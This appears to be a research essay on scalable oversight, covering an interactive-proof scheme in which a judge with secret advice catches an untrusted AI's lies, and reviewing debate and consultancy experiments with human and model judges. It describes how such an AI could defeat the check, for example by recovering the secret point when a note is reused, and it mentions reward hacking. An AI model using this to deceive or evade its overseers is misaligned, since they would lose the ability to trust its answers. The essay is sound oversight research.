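Every method so far is meant to work even if the AI system has read everything the pharmacist has. If she can keep part of her advice secret, one untrusted AI system can prove to her the answer to any yes/no question, including undecidable ones. *Quantum Information and the PCP Theorem* (Raz, 2005) proved this for a judge whose advice is a quantum state. *Are Quantum States Exponentially Long Vectors?* (Aaronson) pointed out that ordinary randomised advice works just as well.

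Randomised advice is a string drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on the question's length. A machine working alone gains nothing from it, because some fixed string would work equally well. It helps when the judge can question an AI system that knows the distribution but not which string the judge drew.

The method encodes all the answers in one polynomial of low degree. Suppose a question has two bits, where x₁ is 1 if the patient takes the antibiotic and x₂ is 1 if the patient takes the blood thinner. The right answer is 1, for "dangerous", only if both bits are 1. The polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ gives the right answer in all four cases, and it can also be evaluated at other points. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. A trusted office picks a random point, say (17, 5), calculates g(17, 5) = 85, and gives the pharmacist a secret note with the point and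 the value.

When a patient takes both drugs, the question is the point (1, 1), and the pharmacist proceeds as follows:

1. She works out the line through (1, 1) and her secret point. It consists of the points (1 + 4s, 1 + s), where s runs from 0 to 100. The question is at s = 0 and her secret point is at s = 4.
2. She sends the line to the AI system without revealing which point on it she holds.
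3. The system has to reply with a polynomial in s, of degree at most 2, that gives the value of g all along the line. The honest reply is 1 + 5s + 4s².
4. She tests the reply at s = 4 and gets 1 + 20 + 64 = 85, which matches her note. She then reads off the value at s = 0, which is 1, so the combination is dangerous.

To convince her that the combination is safe, the system would have to send a different polynomial that equals 0 at s = 0. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the false one matches the true one at no more than two of the other 100 points on the line. The system cannot tell which of those 100 points she holds, so she catches the lie with probability at least 98%.

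An ordinary spot check, in which she secretly knows the answer to one random question, is much weaker because she would miss a false answer to any other question. Here the answers are all values of one polynomial, so a false answer at one point forces false values almost everywhere on the line.

The note stays short even for long questions. *PDQP/qpoly = ALL* (Aaronson, 2018) uses a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of bits in the question. For 100-bit questions and remainders after division by 10,007, the note contains 101 numbers of 14 bits each, or 1,414 bits, and a lie has at most about a 1% chance of succeeding. A table of all the answers would take about 10³⁰ bits.

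This does not contradict the result that a judge who settles k coin flips through debate needs a description of about k bits, because that result covers judges whose whole rule the debaters know. If the system knew the note, then for any question it could find a false polynomial that passes the test. Because false replies can pass, nobody can recover the answers from the note by searching for replies that would pass.

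The theorem doesn't give a practical method of oversight, because whoever calculates the value in the note must know every answer before the first question arrives. Raz also assumes that the pharmacist can completely trust whoever prepares the advice. An office could prepare the note for the trial list, which has only 1,000 answers. The note would take 110 bits, and a lie would succeed at most about 1% of the time. But an office that has the list could send it to the pharmacist instead.

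Using a note twice also reveals the secret point. Suppose the next patient takes only the antibiotic, so the question is (1, 0). The line through this point and (17, 5) crosses the first line only at (17, 5), so the system can find the secret point and make any later lie agree with the note. Using a fresh note for each question prevents this, but takes about 1.4 million bits for 1,000 questions of 100 bits. Raz describes a way to ask two questions at once with one note, using the plane through both questions and the secret point. The resources this method needs grow exponentially with the number of questions.

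The pharmacist must also be able to send the line. If the AI system instead delivers one written message of w bits without hearing from her first, and her trusted advice has a bits, Aaronson's *QMA/qpoly ⊆ PSPACE/poly* shows that a(w + 1) must be at least 2ⁿ for n-bit questions, up to a constant factor. For 100-bit questions, advice and message of equal length would each need about 10¹⁵ bits.

The judge's power to settle every question depends on the secrecy of her advice. In a public-coin protocol, her message to the AI system has to be a random string that is independent of her advice, so she cannot send the line, which depends on her secret point. According to Aaronson, a judge with randomised advice can then decide only problems in NP/poly, whose yes answers have short witnesses that a polynomial-time machine with ordinary advice can check. Without advice, Goldwasser and Sipser proved,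 public coins do as well as private coins in short interactive proofs.

Few evaluators have secret knowledge that they could use to test an AI system's answers. A pharmacist's textbooks are public, and the system was probably trained on them. She may have information that the system lacks, such as how a patient looked this morning, but that observation doesn't encode the answers to other questions, so she can't use it to test the system's answers to them.

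## Testing the model against experiments with evaluators

If an evaluator's knowledge works like an advice string and her reasoning like a number of steps, then extra knowledge and extra reasoning should help with different questions. A reference book should help the pharmacist when the answer depends on a fact she can't derive, such as the antibiotic's effect on the enzyme, while more time should help when the answer follows from what she already knows, as with the eleven medicines. Debate should help more with the eleven medicines, because two debaters can do her reasoning for her but, under optimal play, can't settle a fact that doesn't follow from what she knows. They can settle such a fact only if she can check something outside the debate, such as a patient's record.

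Researchers ran the experiments below for other purposes, so each one tests these predictions only in part.

### Judges who cannot see a text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied judges who lack a text separately from judges who reason less well. They took 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks and had copies of the language model Gemini Pro 1.5 debate the answers. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth task used images.

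When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone. On the five tasks without an article, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the strongest and weakest judges did worse.

This result does not contradict the prediction, although it appears to, because the limit on what a debate can teach a judge did not apply. The debaters could quote the article, and a tool told the judge whether each quotation was genuine, so she was like a pharmacist who can open the disputed record. The weak results on reasoning are harder to explain. The theory guarantees a correct verdict only under optimal play, and nobody had trained these models to debate or to judge debates. Giving the judge the whole article worked better than debate for every judge. Asking judges to reason step by step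 either made no clear difference or lowered their accuracy.

A more capable judge does not make up for a missing source document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three language models whether source documents supported 1,100 claims. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. This fits the prediction that reasoning cannot replace a missing fact, but the task almost guarantees that result, since nobody can know what an unseen document supports. In a related test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. With long documents, the source hardly helped, apparently because the judge couldn't use so much text.

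Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding a text is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability, because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a false argument that is too sophisticated to follow. They gave weak judges expert-level questions without hiding anything. After standard debates, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between the two disputed answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two AI consultants could change their minds and worked together to find the point where they disagreed. However, the judges nearly always accept an answer that both consultants agree on, so this gain depends mainly on the consultants. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are generally honest.

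Debate has done better on reasoning when researchers used it to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI judge supervised a stronger model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to get good scores without doing the task well. The researchers list the similar designs and training data of the judge and the trained model as a limitation, because people and a superhuman AI system would differ more. But this similarity helps in testing the advice model, because the two probably knew much the same facts and differed mainly in how well they reasoned.

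*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### People with right and wrong beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on 507 people, again without hiding a text. Each person judged a single question about one of ten scientific or technological developments that few non-experts know well. About half began with a false general belief. For example, someone might believe that supersonic aircraft have never existed, and then judge a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

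Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 judges, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. People who start at 41% would rise to about 50% if they simply guessed again, and 53 out of 92 is only about one and a half standard errors above that. The result is better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to the truth. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

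Another experiment by Carro and colleagues bears on whether a debate can add to a judge's advice, which by definition she can reuse for other questions. After the debate, people answered a different question on the same general topic, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers conclude that the benefit carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant.

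*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also studied prior beliefs. Thirty-four people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged 121 factual claims in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The AI advisers were all copies of GPT-4o and could cite scientific sources. The study's best-known finding is that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 among sceptics.

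| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Debate's lead over consultancy differed between the groups because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. Among judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for a false one, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. The difference in debate's lead is uncertain, since the 4.7-point lead was not statistically significant and neither was the test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief (p = 0.13). The study therefore gives little reason to think that a judge's starting beliefs change how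 much she gains from a debate.

### People with a search engine and twenty minutes

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people access to more facts and more time, which helped less than one might expect. Their two experiments used questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation of Lojban, an artificial language. The AI system's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

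In one experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting freely with a language model. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI system alone (75%). Those who had first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the AI system's accuracy. The arguments did help on the questions the AI system got wrong.

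In the other experiment, 106 people each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about twenty minutes. Half also received research questions written by GPT-4 and meant to help them check the answer. This half was right 73% of the time and the other half 74%. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

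The research made people more confident in the AI system's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Several said they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the answer. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. The web presumably held most of the missing facts, but people with no background in surgery could not tell which page mattered. Since the participants received both a library and time to use it, the experiment can't show which of the two was still insufficient.

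The same team also re-examined an influential 2022 study in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reports from the transcripts that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up right had written an average of 4.5 messages per question, while those who ended up wrong had written 5.6. People who asked the model nothing did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

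That strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI system alone, without any checking. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the system is right 70% of the time, independently of what she knows. Together they score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, which is 79%. But if the system is right on every question she can answer, the strategy scores 70%, the same as the system alone.

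The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. Results from another set of questions support it. Those questions were about stories too long to read within the five-minute limit, so nobody could have known the answers beforehand, and the length of the conversation was unrelated to accuracy. If the explanation is right, the early success depended on advice that the people had and the AI system lacked, and this advantage shrinks as AI systems become more knowledgeable.

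### Fixed texts and longer thinking

Language models make it easier to add knowledge and reasoning separately. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models as judges that chose the better of two answers. In one condition, the judge first read a rubric, a list of criteria that was the same for every question in a category. In another, it first read seven labelled examples. In a third, which the paper calls thinking, it had no extra text but wrote out its reasoning before deciding. The table shows accuracy in percent for judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

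| Judge and task | No help | Rubric | Seven examples | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, safety | 71.6 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| 1.7 billion, reasoning | 65.8 | 63.4 | 66.1 | 86.9 |
| 4 billion, safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 77.1 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 96.1 |

This result matches the prediction better than any other here. The rubric is close to an advice string, since somebody wrote it in advance for a whole category of questions. It helped most on safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge might not know. Labelled examples also helped mainly on safety, while thinking helped most on mathematics and code.

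However, the safety rubric explains what the benchmark counts as a good answer, so it adds more knowledge of the marking scheme than of the world. A text is also useful only to a judge that can apply it. The rubric lowered the accuracy of a judge with 0.6 billion parameters on safety from 47.8% to 44.0%. The published results don't include a judge with both a rubric and thinking, so we can't tell from them whether the two work better together.

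Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, seem to supply all four combinations. They asked GPT-4o to choose between long factual texts, after inserting errors into one of them. With a simple instruction to pick the better text, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time, and a tool that checked facts by web search raised this to 81%. With detailed instructions, which included writing its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without the tool and 80% with it.

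Whenever the web search tool ran, the same fact-checking program made the final decision under both sets of instructions. The 81% and the 80% therefore come from largely the same verdicts. They don't show how a more careful judge would use the search results, so they aren't good evidence that web search adds little for a judge who thinks first. The rise from 63% to 78% is more informative. Better instructions gave the judge no new facts about the texts, so many of its apparent gaps in knowledge were failures to use what it already knew.

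### What these comparisons mix together

A hidden article belongs to one question, so in the advice model it is a witness rather than advice. Experiments with hidden articles measure how much a judge gains from the text relevant to that question, whereas advice is a body of knowledge shared across questions. Recchia and colleagues' participants show how hard it can be to find the relevant part of such a body of knowledge. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because a stronger language model usually knows more as well.

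Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, write that it is "not obvious how to adjust" for how much information or intelligence each protocol gives the judge. In a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems, they gave some debaters a calculator and the judge none. A calculator saves steps without adding facts, so this comes closer to testing a gap in reasoning alone, and debate did better than the alternatives they tried. They also warn against relying on the judge's accuracy. A judge who believes whatever an AI system says will be very accurate as long as the system is honest, but she is not overseeing it. They therefore measure how much better an AI system scores when it argues for the true answer than for the false one.

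A text with no relevant facts can still change a judge's accuracy. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and gave it profiles of their human participants, including age, education and beliefs about COVID-19. Half of the participants were sceptics, yet accuracy after debates rose from 69.8% to 77.3%, even when the debaters could not see the profile. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given the source for a different question found 76% of the marked errors, compared with 61% when it had no source. It found more because it raised more objections, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An experiment on advice therefore needs a control group that receives an irrelevant text of the same length, and it must count false alarms as well as errors found.

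### A two-by-two design

A cleaner experiment would vary reference material and time independently. Researchers would finish a pharmacology handbook before anyone chose the questions, so that it could not be tailored to them. They would then randomly assign pharmacists to four groups, one for each combination of book (the handbook or an irrelevant book of equal length) and time per question (five minutes or an hour). The figures in this table are all invented and show the percentage of right verdicts on four kinds of question.

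| Kind of question | No handbook, 5 min | No handbook, 1 hour | Handbook, 5 min | Handbook, 1 hour | Effect of handbook | Effect of time | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing fact | 55 | 57 | 80 | 86 | 27 | 4 | +4 |
| Long derivation from known facts | 56 | 78 | 57 | 80 | 1.5 | 22.5 | +1 |
| Long derivation from a missing fact | 52 | 54 | 58 | 82 | 17 | 13 | +22 |
| Derivation whose result is in the handbook | 55 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 16.5 | 14.5 | −25 |

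The main effect of the handbook is its average benefit over the two time limits. In the top row, it adds 25 points in five minutes and 29 in an hour, so the main effect is 27. The extra time adds 2 points without the handbook and 6 with it, so the main effect of time is 4. The interaction is the handbook's benefit in an hour minus its benefit in five minutes, or 29 − 25 = 4.

In the top two rows, one main effect is large and the other small, so we can say that the pharmacists lacked either a fact or time. The bottom two rows have similar main effects, and an experimenter who looked only at those would think the questions were alike, but their interactions are opposite. When the derivation starts from a missing fact, the handbook and the hour are each nearly useless alone, so an overseer has to provide both. When the handbook already contains the result, either is enough, because stored results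 can replace steps. A large negative interaction is therefore a sign of stored computation.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many verdicts. With 400 independent verdicts in each group, the standard error is about 2.3 points for a main effect and 4.6 for an interaction. The 22 and the −25 would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but the 4 could easily be chance. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so two remedies that both work well can appear to interfere with each other.

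An evaluator given an hour does not necessarily do twelve times as much useful reasoning as one given five minutes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats effort, the mental load of each check, expertise and fatigue as separate influences on whether a person checks correctly. If a pharmacist carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects a prescription at the first apparent problem, a safe prescription that needs 20 checks has a 67% chance of passing. Researchers should therefore record how many checks people make as well as how long they take. With language models as judges, they could set the length of the reasoning directly. Running Jayarao and colleagues' rubrics with thinking switched on would complete a first version of the design.

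Repeating the experiment with debates would test the remaining prediction. When a question needs a long derivation from known facts, a good debate should raise the five-minute score from 56 towards the 78 that people reach in an hour. When the pharmacist is missing a single fact, the score of 55 without the handbook should hardly change unless the debaters can point to something the pharmacist can check. If it rose anyway, the truth would be easier for real debaters to defend than the theory of optimal play assumes.
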